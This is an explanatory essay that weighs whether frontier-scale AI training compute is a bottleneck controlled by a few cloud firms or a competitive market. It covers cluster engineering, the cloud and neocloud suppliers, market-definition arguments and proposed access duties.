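# Is Frontier-Scale Training Compute a Bottleneck or a Competitive Market?

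## What frontier training needs and who sells it

Frontier-scale training compute is the chips, networking and electric power needed to train an AI model as large as the most capable ones of its time. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. A cluster is a group of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one training job. Labs, the companies or divisions that train frontier models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some labs own their clusters and others rent them, and people disagree about whether the firms that rent them out control access to something their customers cannot do without. The disagreement is partly about engineering.

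### Inside a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers first split the training text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The system then repeats a cycle called the training step, which *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes sequences of tokens and predicts the next token at each position. In the backward pass, the software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how much that parameter contributed to the errors. In the third phase, the accelerator adds up the gradients from successive portions of a batch of text, because it seldom has enough memory to process the whole batch at once. Finally, the weight update shifts every parameter in the direction that reduces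 the error. A typical batch holds one to ten million tokens. One batch for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could hold about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which is about 125,000 tokens long.

A single accelerator is too slow and has too little memory for frontier training. Avesani and colleagues ran GPT-2, a small model with about 128 million parameters, on one Nvidia chip and processed 105,000 tokens a second, or three billion in about eight hours. The same chip would need more than three years to process a trillion tokens with a model ten times larger, assuming, roughly, that speed falls in proportion to model size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes before training starts, and training often needs four to ten times that much memory. A high-end accelerator has tens of gigabytes, or at best a few hundred.

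So developers split the work. In data parallelism, each accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. Before each update, the accelerators pool their gradients so that the copies stay identical. At every step they exchange about as much data as the model itself takes up, which is 256 megabytes for GPT-2 and, by the same arithmetic, 200 gigabytes for the 100-billion-parameter model. If the model does not fit on one chip, developers also split the model, either by placing successive layers on different chips or by dividing the arithmetic inside each layer. Dividing the arithmetic typically adds four rounds of communication per layer for each trip forward and back through the model. Large runs combine all three methods.

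A warehouse full of accelerators becomes a cluster only when a network can carry this traffic. The chips work in lockstep, and the slowest transfer determines how long each round of communication lasts (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, 2026). The paper, by engineers at OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and other firms, presents data from a single pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs. At that scale, one late transfer can delay the whole job and leave GPUs idle, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). The companies' remedy is a network protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a broken one within microseconds.

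Distance between chips also slows communication. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings. Compared with two chips in the same rack, the delay was 7 times as long between racks in one zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Smaller clusters can also run into trouble. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers training the open model Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Switzerland, had to modify the model setup to run reliably on 4,096 GPUs. It concludes that communication limits such training more than the raw speed of the chips does.

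Labs therefore shop for compute as a package. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the ordinary internet, lists the assumptions behind centralised training: a fast network of known layout, identical accelerators, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. If developers can relax these conditions, they can buy from many more sellers.

### Training and inference

The package matters most for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for its intended uses, with less computing and more human labour. Inference is the computing done each time the finished model answers a question.

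Users' questions don't depend on one another, so an operator can spread inference over many separate groups of machines and add or drop groups as demand changes. The aim is to reply quickly, and Si and colleagues describe the traffic as small and medium-sized messages that must arrive with little delay, in contrast to the heavy simultaneous flows of training. The same accelerators can do both jobs, and training and inference have become less distinct because "reasoning" models use extra computing both to learn to work through problems and to do so for each user. Still, a provider with a few thousand chips and a modest network can run a decent inference business but have nothing to offer a lab planning a frontier training run.

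### From chip design to lab

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, describes a supply chain that starts with chip designers. Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI GPUs in the estimates the note cites, and gross margins above 70%. AMD is its closest rival, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators. Nearly all of these firms have their chips made by TSMC of Taiwan, whose leadership put the share of the world's AI accelerators made with its technology at 99% in 2024. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. A data-centre developer finds a site, secures power and constructs the building and its cooling, which can take years. A cloud provider then fills the building with networked accelerators and rents the computing to the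 lab that trains the model.

Few large firms work at only one stage of the supply chain. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out capacity and trains its Gemini models. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents capacity to it. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave and has agreed, through to 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. A cloud provider that also trains models may have reason to serve its own lab first when chips are scarce. Jackson and Hogg treat this as a risk to watch. When they wrote, no competition authority had completed an enforcement case about AI infrastructure.

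Chip design and cluster rental are separate links in the supply chain. Nvidia's lead in chips does not by itself make cluster rental a bottleneck, just as a dominant aircraft maker does not give one airline control of air travel. But the two can be connected, because a chip designer that decides who receives scarce chips also influences who can rent them out.

### The owners

The hyperscalers are the largest data-centre owners, namely Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that they own most of the world's AI computing power. Because AI chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's rated 8-bit speed relative to Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

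Hyperscalers rent only some of their accelerators to customers. They give others to their own labs and use others for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses is the largest. Chips that an owner keeps for its own use are captive capacity, which outside labs cannot rent. Most of Meta's chips are captive.

Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, often to a handful of big customers. CoreWeave, the largest, began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner. Others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI puts the rest at dozens or more. Verdict's *Neoclouds* describes them as a complement to the hyperscalers, filling niches and depending on other companies' buildings and power. Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds* instead credits them with giving customers a choice, after years in which anyone who wanted AI infrastructure had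 to go to a hyperscaler. The niche description now looks outdated, since *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. But Microsoft is a customer of neoclouds as well as a competitor, because it rents capacity from them and then rents it on to its own customers.

A lab can also own its chips. Elon Musk's xAI did so before SpaceX acquired it, and Epoch AI calls it the only major stand-alone lab that owned most of the chips it used. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all of theirs, though Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Governments pay for supercomputers such as Alps, usually for academic or military work. They also back the "sovereign AI" projects that made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most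 of those projects.

### How a lab gets hold of a cluster

Buying chips gives a lab the most control, but the lab must raise the capital and find a powered building to put them in. Renting by the hour requires no commitment and suits experiments and small models, but it works only when the seller has enough idle machines on the same network. A lab that needs a fixed block of chips can reserve it for some months, but pays for the whole block even when some chips are idle.

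The remaining way is to sign for a cluster that nobody has built yet. Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, has a five-year contract worth $1.32 billion with an AI lab it has not named. According to NDTV Profit's *What Are AI Neoclouds*, Sharon AI expects to install more than 62,000 Nvidia GPUs in New Zealand by mid-2027 and to receive its first revenue in the first half of that year. OpenAI has a far larger deal, a five-year agreement with Oracle for $300 billion of cloud capacity. Shortage pushes labs to make such early commitments. By September 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of GPU cloud companies, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That is an exaggeration, but a lab would have struggled to get a large cluster at short notice.

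### Scarce is not the same as monopolised

For competition policy, a bottleneck is an input that rivals need, cannot replace or duplicate in time, and can get from only one or a few firms. All of these conditions must hold, so an input that everyone needs is not a bottleneck if dozens of firms sell it.

Market power is the ability to hold prices above the competitive level, or to worsen terms, without losing enough customers to make it unprofitable. It is different from scarcity. Suppose a town has 100 guest rooms with 50 different owners, and 300 people want to stay for a festival. The nightly price rises from $60 to $200. Every owner collects a scarcity rent, the extra income that comes from holding something in fixed supply when demand jumps. But no owner controls the price, because one who asks for $250 loses the guest to the house next door, and one who leaves a room empty only loses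 $200. By contrast, the single owner of a village's spring can have market power even when water is plentiful. If the spring yields twice the water anyone could drink, the owner can still fence it, sell half the flow and charge a high price.

High prices and waiting lists for accelerators therefore reveal little on their own, since prices rise both when demand outruns supply in a competitive market and when one seller controls the supply. The two cases differ in how many independent sellers there are, whether anyone holds capacity back, and whether new supply can arrive. Even in a competitive market, a shortage can give a middling supplier some temporary leverage, because unhappy customers can't switch when every rival is full. According to Jackson and Hogg, a shortage may lead large firms to hoard chips or favour preferred partners, but it may also help smaller providers win big orders,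 because buyers will take capacity from anyone who has it.

The number of sellers depends on how the market is defined. A market is the set of products, and the area, within which customers could realistically switch. A common test is whether a single firm that owned everything in the proposed set could profitably raise its price by about 5%. If it couldn't, because customers would switch to something outside the set, the set is too narrow. Jackson and Hogg cite a combined share of over 60% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud services worldwide, but that figure covers web hosting and file storage as well as AI, and they note that they have not defined any markets. The shares could be quite different for rented accelerators of every kind, and different again for clusters large enough for a frontier run. Japan's competition authority, whose work they summarise, expects Nvidia to keep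 its lead in chips for training while inference may become more competitive, which is a reason to treat the two separately. Because the business changes so fast, Jackson and Hogg suggest that shares of forward orders may be more informative than shares of last year's sales.

### Why the label matters

Lawmakers have usually justified making a company serve all customers on fair terms by arguing that it controls a bottleneck. In telecoms, where one company owned the network, regulators often required it to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed access duties for dominant suppliers of AI infrastructure, so that the supplier of a key input cannot favour some customers over others. Jackson and Hogg doubt that the telecoms model fits such a fast-moving technology, and note that a "fair" price would be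 hard to define where suppliers spend so much on research. Some economists think early intervention is unnecessary. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that each large firm wants cheap, competitive supply in the layers where it is weak, and that at least seven major firms may end up active in several layers at once.

A duty to serve makes sense when a few firms control access to training compute. Without the duty, those firms can choose which labs train at the frontier, including labs that compete with their own. If no firm has that control, the duty has little benefit, but it still brings compliance costs and may discourage companies from building.

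One view is that a few cloud companies control the clusters needed for frontier training, and so can decide who gets to compete. Another is that many suppliers compete to build and rent out those clusters, and there is a shortage now because demand has grown faster than anyone could build them.

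## The case that a few firms control access

American competition scholars and anti-monopoly campaigners have done most to develop the view that a few cloud companies control training compute. In an early version for the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank, Vipra and Myers West (2023) called compute a key bottleneck in training large models and argued that its scarcity gave market power to the few companies that had it (*Computational Power and AI*). Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) made the fuller legal case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the industry into layers (chips, cloud, models and applications) and argued that firms dominating the lower layers can use that position against companies in the layers above. Ramzanali (2025) drafted legislation along these lines in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator,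 a research group that Sitaraman directs. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, argued in *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025) that governments should regulate cloud computing as a utility.

These writers often cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent inquiries would be. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also wants more competition among compute providers, and warns in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) that waiting too long could entrench the large incumbents.

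Most of this work is about cloud computing as a whole. Applied to training clusters, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster.
2. Few companies own such clusters.
3. A rival can't build its own in time to compete.
4. The owners also invest in, sell to and compete with the labs that depend on them.
5. So the owners can decide which labs get to compete.

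### Why a lab needs a very large cluster

The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines. By 2025 the leading machines had over 100,000 AI chips, required billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

Vipra and Myers West conclude that anyone who wants to compete in large models will eventually have to build one bigger than the current best. They estimate that GPT-3's final training run cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million, and that training GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million overall, including trial and error. Universities had already fallen far behind, with the largest academic model using only 1% of the computing used for the largest industry model.

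A company can avoid some of this cost by downloading an open model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and adapting it. Narechania and Sitaraman don't think this solves the problem. Somebody still has to train the open model on a large cluster, and the companies that build on it still need a cloud provider to run it at scale. The developer can also attach conditions, as in the Llama 3.1 licence, which requires Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users.

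DeepSeek complicates this part of the argument. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, grants that this small Chinese company matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources. The best reply is that once efficient methods are known, a lab with ten times as many chips can use them to train something better. If so, a lab needs a huge cluster to stay at the frontier, but perhaps not to follow close behind it.

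Some who hold this view add that the cloud companies encourage the demand for scale. In *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a 2025 submission to the European Commission, the Open Markets Institute argues that the big cloud companies favour very large models because they control the computing power these models need, and that smaller models may sometimes give better results. The point about smaller models is in tension with the rest of the case, because if smaller models can compete, labs don't need the big clusters and owning them confers less power.

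### Who could build another one

Cloud infrastructure is expensive to build, and Narechania and Sitaraman quote a description of the cost as "bigger than building a cellular network". Ramzanali points to scarce specialised chips, the cost of energy and water, and economies of scale in building data centres. According to Vipra and Myers West, running scarce hardware well also takes specialised knowledge, much of which nobody has written down.

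Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that most businesses can't feasibly duplicate cloud infrastructure. They connect this with the essential-facilities doctrine, the idea in American antitrust law that a monopolist must sometimes share a facility its competitors can't reasonably replicate. But "most businesses" is the wrong test for a bottleneck, because a few well-funded entrants could be enough for competition. Carmakers compete even though most businesses couldn't build a car factory.

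The argument is stronger when it rests on construction time. Suppose a new data centre takes two years to build and training compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. A frontier run will then use about 17 times as much compute when the data centre opens as when construction began. Part of that growth may come from faster chips and longer runs, so the cluster needn't be 17 times as large. But a newcomer that copies today's best cluster will still be behind when its data centre opens.

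Existing owners must also keep building, because their current clusters will soon be too small. A better chance of getting the next batch of chips and power helps them most, but a long-established cloud business doesn't guarantee it.

### Suppliers with a stake in the outcome

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can be a lab's supplier, investor, customer and competitor at the same time. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google's parent Alphabet at least $2 billion in Anthropic. All three also develop their own models. A lab that rents compute from one of them is therefore paying a company that may profit if a different lab succeeds.

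Narechania and Sitaraman describe two ways such a supplier could hurt a rival without refusing to deal with it. In a price squeeze, the supplier charges competitors a high price for the input while its own business gets it cheaply. In a supply squeeze, it serves competitors last when the input is short. American courts have been unsympathetic to price-squeeze claims, and antitrust cases can take years, so the two scholars want rules that apply in advance. One of their proposals is structural separation, which would bar a cloud company from also owning models and applications. In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, the Open Markets Institute asks the European Union for separation and a duty to offer access on fair terms.

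A cloud company's conflict of interest makes it profitable to shut out a rival lab only if the lab has no other supplier. Suppose the company would earn $100 million by renting a cluster to an independent lab, but expects the lab's model to take $300 million of profit from its own. If nobody else can supply the cluster, refusing leaves the company $200 million better off. If another supplier would, the company loses the $300 million anyway, and the $100 million as well. Three cloud companies might all prefer that the lab never got a cluster, but each would rather rent it one than let another company do so.

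Some economists doubt that even a sole supplier poses this danger. According to the one-monopoly-profit theory, a monopolist can collect all the available profit by charging more for its input, so it gains nothing by driving out a customer that uses the input well. Narechania and Sitaraman think the theory's exceptions may apply here. They cite the legal scholar Philip Weiser, who argued that a gatekeeper can sometimes hold up other companies' products to extract extra revenue, which discourages future innovation.

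The best evidence of actual conduct comes from an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Ramzanali reports that cloud companies gave better prices to their partners, especially model developers they had invested in, and that one company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. The Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes giving startups lower priority as something hyperscalers do in general, but Ramzanali's paper attributes it to one company. The incident is good evidence that a cloud company can put a startup at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence that its investment was the reason, because a seller with no investments might also favor its biggest customer in a shortage.

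The Open Markets Institute makes the broadest claim. It argues that the big cloud companies give their own models and their partners' models priority for training compute, and that challengers have little choice but to become partners. Similarly, the AI Now Institute told the FTC in 2023 that small companies must obtain computing credits or strike some other deal with Big Tech. Nie, Skeadas and colleagues add in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (2025) that these partnerships lock in exclusive access and make entry harder for rivals.

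Some of the evidence for exclusivity is now out of date. When Vipra and Myers West wrote in 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for both training and inference. OpenAI has since signed its $300 billion agreement with Oracle. Anthropic has taken investment from all three big cloud companies, according to Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. A lab with three rival backers can use competing offers to negotiate better terms, so the argument that a few firms control access applies much better to a new lab that has no backer and lacks that leverage.

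### Evidence from the rest of the cloud business

Much of the case against the cloud companies concerns customers who run websites, databases and office software. These customers find it hard to switch providers. Narechania and Sitaraman cite businesses that said even a 20% discount wouldn't persuade them to. Only some of the reasons apply to labs.

Egress fees, which a cloud company charges when customers move data out, matter little for training. OpenAI's tokens average about four characters, so ten trillion tokens of text would fill roughly 40 terabytes. At ten cents a gigabyte, moving that data would cost about $4,000. Images and video take up far more space, but moving even 10,000 terabytes would cost only $1 million, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions a training run can cost.

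Software lock-in affects labs differently from ordinary cloud customers. An ordinary customer may have built its business on dozens of a cloud company's own services, and would have to rewrite code and retrain staff to leave. A lab's ability to switch depends more on the type of chip it uses. It can move code written for Nvidia's chips fairly easily to another provider that has them, but it has fewer providers to choose from if it has tuned its software for Google's or Amazon's chips. Vipra and Myers West found that some AI companies hesitated to use the cloud companies' own chips for this reason.

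Cloud companies give startups free credits while they are choosing their systems, and give large customers private discounts for promising to spend a certain amount. According to Vipra and Myers West, they also offer deep discounts to large AI labs, sometimes along with an investment and before the lab has launched a product. Smaller providers can't easily match these offers. But a lab that gets cheap computing because several suppliers want its business also benefits from competition, at least until it commits to a contract.

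Profit margins are less useful evidence. The Open Markets Institute says the dominant cloud companies consistently earn margins of 20–40%, and treats this as a sign of weak competition. But the figure covers their cloud businesses as a whole, and margins on training clusters could be much higher or lower.

### The trouble with cloud revenue shares

The most common number in this debate is the combined market share of the three biggest cloud companies. In his 2026 essay, Ramzanali gives Amazon 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, for a total of 62%, which he rounds to two-thirds. His 2025 paper gave 31%, 24% and 11%. The Open Markets Institute writes that the three control two-thirds of global cloud *capacity*, but Ramzanali's figures are shares of revenue, which can differ greatly from shares of capacity.

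The strongest objection to the bottleneck view is that none of these figures measures the supply of training clusters. Suppose one company earns 30% of all cloud revenue, from storage and web hosting, and another earns 1%, all from a single cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Only the second could host a frontier training run. Revenue figures also leave out the chips that owners keep for themselves. In its work on European AI policy, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, also describes conventional cloud infrastructure as fundamentally different from what large-scale training requires.

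Shares of cloud revenue could overstate or understate concentration in frontier-scale compute. The three largest cloud providers may have a smaller share of rented accelerators than of cloud revenue, because neoclouds specialise in AI. But the market for the largest clusters may be more concentrated than the market for cloud services, because fewer companies can supply 100,000 accelerators on one network than can provide ordinary services such as web hosting.

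Ramzanali's more relevant figure is that the three companies operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. This excludes ordinary web hosting, but it counts buildings rather than chips, and many of those buildings may be suited only to inference. Other operators still run the remaining four in ten. Epoch AI's estimate that hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power is better evidence of concentration, although it includes chips that nobody can rent.

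General cloud shares help explain who can build training clusters, even though they don't measure who has them. Ramzanali argues that large cloud profits let the parent companies steer the AI market. Amazon's cloud business brings in 66% of the company's profits. A company with that income can order chips years ahead, absorb the loss from a bad investment and use a new data centre for its own work until customers arrive. If size is a big advantage in ordinary cloud computing, it should be a bigger one in AI training, where one cluster costs billions.

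This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the three giants are well placed, not that others are shut out. Vipra and Myers West supply some of the evidence against that stronger claim. In 2023 Nvidia gave the smaller providers CoreWeave and Lambda preferential access to its H100 chips, partly to create competition for the big cloud companies. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as collateral. At that point Nvidia had more say than Microsoft over who got training compute. Even Microsoft, with one of the largest cloud businesses in the world, agreed to rent chips from CoreWeave in a deal potentially worth billions.

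The same episode makes it unclear whether the early writers were describing control or a shortage. In *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*, Politico attributed the bottleneck largely to a lack of advanced chips and quoted Vipra calling compute "the constraint right now".

A shortage can let suppliers choose their customers even if none of them is a monopolist. Suppliers sometimes ration access rather than raise prices until the queue disappears, and Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its hardware in 2023. A supplier that rations can favour the labs it has invested in, and a lab it turns away may have nowhere else to go until the shortage ends.

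## The case that compute is a competitive market

People who think compute is a competitive market argue that no small group of firms decides who gets to train frontier models. They accept that accelerators are short, but expect high rents to attract new suppliers, who will build more clusters until the shortage ends and competition removes the rents. In the meantime, a cloud company that overcharges a lab or makes it wait behind other customers risks losing it to Oracle, CoreWeave or a newer entrant.

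Two papers from 2025 contain most of the evidence, and companies with a stake in the answer supported both. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, commissioned *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) from Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy that says its clients choose the question and the findings are its own. Meyers and Bourreau wrote *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators.

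The funding doesn't make the evidence wrong, and both papers include figures that weaken their case. But AWS asked about compute for generative AI in general, which covers both a bank adapting a small model and a lab planning a frontier run, and much of the evidence is stronger for the bank than for the lab.

Copenhagen Economics lists the signs it would expect in a competitive market: many providers or a growing number of them, buyers who can switch, low or falling concentration, steady investment and falling prices. It finds most of these and concludes that regulation may be premature. Its evidence is weakest on concentration. One source it cites says AWS, Microsoft and Google together have about 75% of the public cloud and nearly 96% of new AI projects there. Neither figure measures frontier-scale compute, because the first covers the whole public cloud and the second counts projects that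 vary enormously in size, but the 96% share is hardly evidence of falling concentration.

Meyers and Bourreau use the same source and call the figures a potential concern. But they argue that market shares are a poor guide to a young industry, where firms compete to create new products and nobody knows which will succeed. They prefer to look at who is investing, who can raise money and how often newcomers overtake leaders. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) records a similar worry among competition officials, that conventional indicators may miss competition in fast-moving markets.

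### More than 100 providers

Copenhagen Economics counts more than 100 companies that rent out accelerators, and another 48 that build Nvidia's chips into servers for customers to run themselves. It took the list of rental companies from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. So many new providers would be unlikely to appear in 13 months if incumbents had closed off the market.

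Most of these companies are tiny, though. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) report that the 84 providers they assessed for the rating cover 95% of the rental market by volume. The other 125 therefore share about 5%, or 0.04% each on average. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* recommends 37 providers and puts only one in its top tier. The total also varies by source. A commercial directory, viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026), lists 588 operators but had verified only 157 of them as direct operators.

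Copenhagen Economics concedes in a footnote that it can't tell whether all the providers in its study are substitutes for one another. For a frontier lab, most of them aren't, because a lab that needs 100,000 accelerators on one network can't get them by renting 2,000 from each of 50 companies, unless training across scattered machines becomes practical at that scale.

Even clusters of the same size may not be equivalent, because quality varies widely between providers. SemiAnalysis warns that a cheaper cluster can cost more in the end. Suppose one company charges $2.00 per GPU-hour but loses 20% of the time to faults, while another charges $2.30 and loses 5%. A useful GPU-hour costs $2.50 from the first and about $2.42 from the second.

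A lab needs only a handful of suppliers that can each make a credible offer, and some of the newer cloud companies, or neoclouds, can. CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs by mid-2025, and the largest neocloud contracts now cover about 100,000 GPUs each. Nscale and Lambda have won commitments worth tens of billions of dollars from Anthropic. The number of companies that can supply a frontier cluster is probably closer to ten than 200, but ten would be plenty for competition.

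Small providers also matter as possible future rivals. CoreWeave's revenue grew by an estimated 330% in 2024, compared with 19% for AWS. Growth rates can mislead when companies differ greatly in size, since one that grows 330% from $200 million adds $660 million, while one that grows 19% from $90 billion adds $17 billion. Still, CoreWeave went from small newcomer to OpenAI supplier within a few years, so the list of serious suppliers will probably change. It is unclear how many of the newcomers can carry their debts.

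### Buyers who use several suppliers

In a Google Cloud survey that Copenhagen Economics cites, 93% of organisations used more than one source of computing for generative AI. In another, by the research firm IDC, about half relied mainly on their own or privately dedicated machines. Neither survey provides much evidence about labs. IDC's results don't separate large firms from small ones, and a company that can run a chatbot for its staff on a few of its own servers may not be able to train a frontier model on them.

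Meyers and Bourreau have more relevant evidence, a table of 13 AI developers and the clouds they used. Eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, used more than one of the five clouds in the table. Copenhagen Economics adds that OpenAI took on Google Cloud as a supplier in 2025, even though OpenAI and Google compete directly in chatbots. Google presumably expected OpenAI to find the computing power elsewhere if Google refused to supply it.

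Using several suppliers can also be a sign of shortage. When flour is scarce, a household may visit three shops because none will sell it a full bag. The shops aren't competing for its business, so none has reason to cut its price. A lab that signs with every cloud company may be in the same position.

Prices depend on whether the lab could move its work elsewhere if one supplier raised its price. Meyers and Bourreau accept this condition and think authorities should watch discounts that depend on a high minimum spend, because these can stop a lab from using other suppliers. But even in a shortage, a lab with three suppliers is much harder to shut out than a lab with one, so having several suppliers may protect a lab's access to compute before it lowers the lab's bills.

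### Falling prices and rising investment

Copenhagen Economics reports that the price of a fixed amount of GPU computing fell by about 74% after inflation between 2019 and 2025, based on data from one unnamed cloud provider. It treats this as consistent with growing competition. But the same paper puts the improvement in chips' performance per dollar at around 30% a year, which alone would cut the cost of computing by about 79% over six years. Better chips could therefore explain the whole fall, even if competition among cloud companies hadn't changed.

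The price of a single type of chip is better evidence. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and less than $2 in 2024. The chip hadn't changed, so the fall must have come from the market. Forbes, which Copenhagen Economics quotes, described neoclouds as "massively undercutting" AWS and Oracle. A few owners in control of the supply could have limited the fall by leaving machines idle, but either they didn't try or it didn't work.

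This evidence ends in 2025. SemiAnalysis's H100 rental index rose about 36% in the year to May 2026, and by Copenhagen Economics' own test, rising prices warrant closer scrutiny. Those who see compute as a competitive market can answer that prices also rise in competitive markets when demand grows faster than supply.

Investment is harder to explain on the bottleneck view. A firm with market power usually profits by restricting supply, but the big cloud companies are expanding it. AWS, Microsoft and Google each planned to spend between $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025. If they were acting together to keep compute scarce, each company's spending would undermine that effort.

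However, not all of this spending adds to the compute that labs can rent. Copenhagen Economics admits that it is unclear how much of Google's spending goes to its own models. If only a few companies can afford such sums, their investment may also make the supply of compute more concentrated, even while they compete fiercely.

### Rival chips

Meyers and Bourreau see signs that Nvidia's lead in accelerators is shrinking. Besides AMD and the cloud companies' own designs, they point to Intel and to start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, whose chips have some advantages in cost or power use. There is also software that lets developers write code once and run it on several makers' chips, but it hasn't reached its potential, partly because each maker implements it differently.

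A lab that wants to train a frontier model has fewer options, because the start-ups' chips are mostly for inference. Meyers and Bourreau cite a Barclays forecast that Nvidia would supply nearly all the chips for frontier training but only about half of those for inference. The forecast probably underrates Google and Amazon, which both supply Anthropic with chips of their own design. But a lab that leaves Nvidia for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium may swap one dependence for another, because Google and Amazon are also cloud companies with their own models. Buying the chips outright, as Anthropic planned to do with TPUs, reduces that dependence.

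Competition in chips may still help labs indirectly. As Google and Amazon push their own chips harder, Nvidia has more reason to keep backing smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, so that it doesn't depend on customers who are replacing its products. Labs benefit as long as their interests align with Nvidia's.

### Smaller models and more inference

Copenhagen Economics expects demand to shift towards work that more suppliers can do. It cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that inference will occupy more than 80% of data-centre accelerators by 2028, up from 40% in 2023. Small models are also improving quickly. In 2024, a Microsoft model with fewer than four billion parameters matched the 2022 score of a Google model with 540 billion on a standard test of knowledge.

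None of this directly helps a firm that wants to train a large model. Even if most customers switch away from hardware that can train such a model, that firm still needs it. Meyers and Bourreau also warn that more choice of suppliers for running models might not mean more choice for training them.

Small models often depend on large ones too. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to copy the behaviour of a large "teacher" that has already been trained. Meyers and Bourreau think a few "master" models could become essential inputs for everyone else, and that their owners might restrict copying once investors demand a return. The labs with the biggest clusters would then have power over smaller developers as well.

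One of two better arguments for the shift is that efficient methods may allow more suppliers to support serious training. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs for $5.6 million. Dozens of cloud companies could supply a cluster of that size. But a lab with far more chips gains more from the same methods.

Demand for inference also makes training clusters less risky to build. An owner who can't find a lab to rent 50,000 accelerators can rent them out for inference instead, so more companies may be willing to build them. But inference customers bid for the same chips, so rapid growth in inference could raise the price labs pay for training.

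### Models that lead for only a few months

Competition among the labs is easier to show. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers with a model that offered the best performance at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically kept that position for only a few months. The economist Jason Furman has called the market for language models "fiercely competitive", though Shishene Jing, who quotes him in ProMarket, argues that investments among the largest companies could weaken their incentive to compete.

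However, the OECD also calls the wider risks to competition "real, persistent and expected to intensify", because a few companies hold much of the compute, data and skilled labour that AI needs. It warns that partnerships with the leading chip and cloud companies could give a handful of firms a decisive advantage. It leaves open whether concentration has harmed competition so far, since that also depends on how the companies behave.

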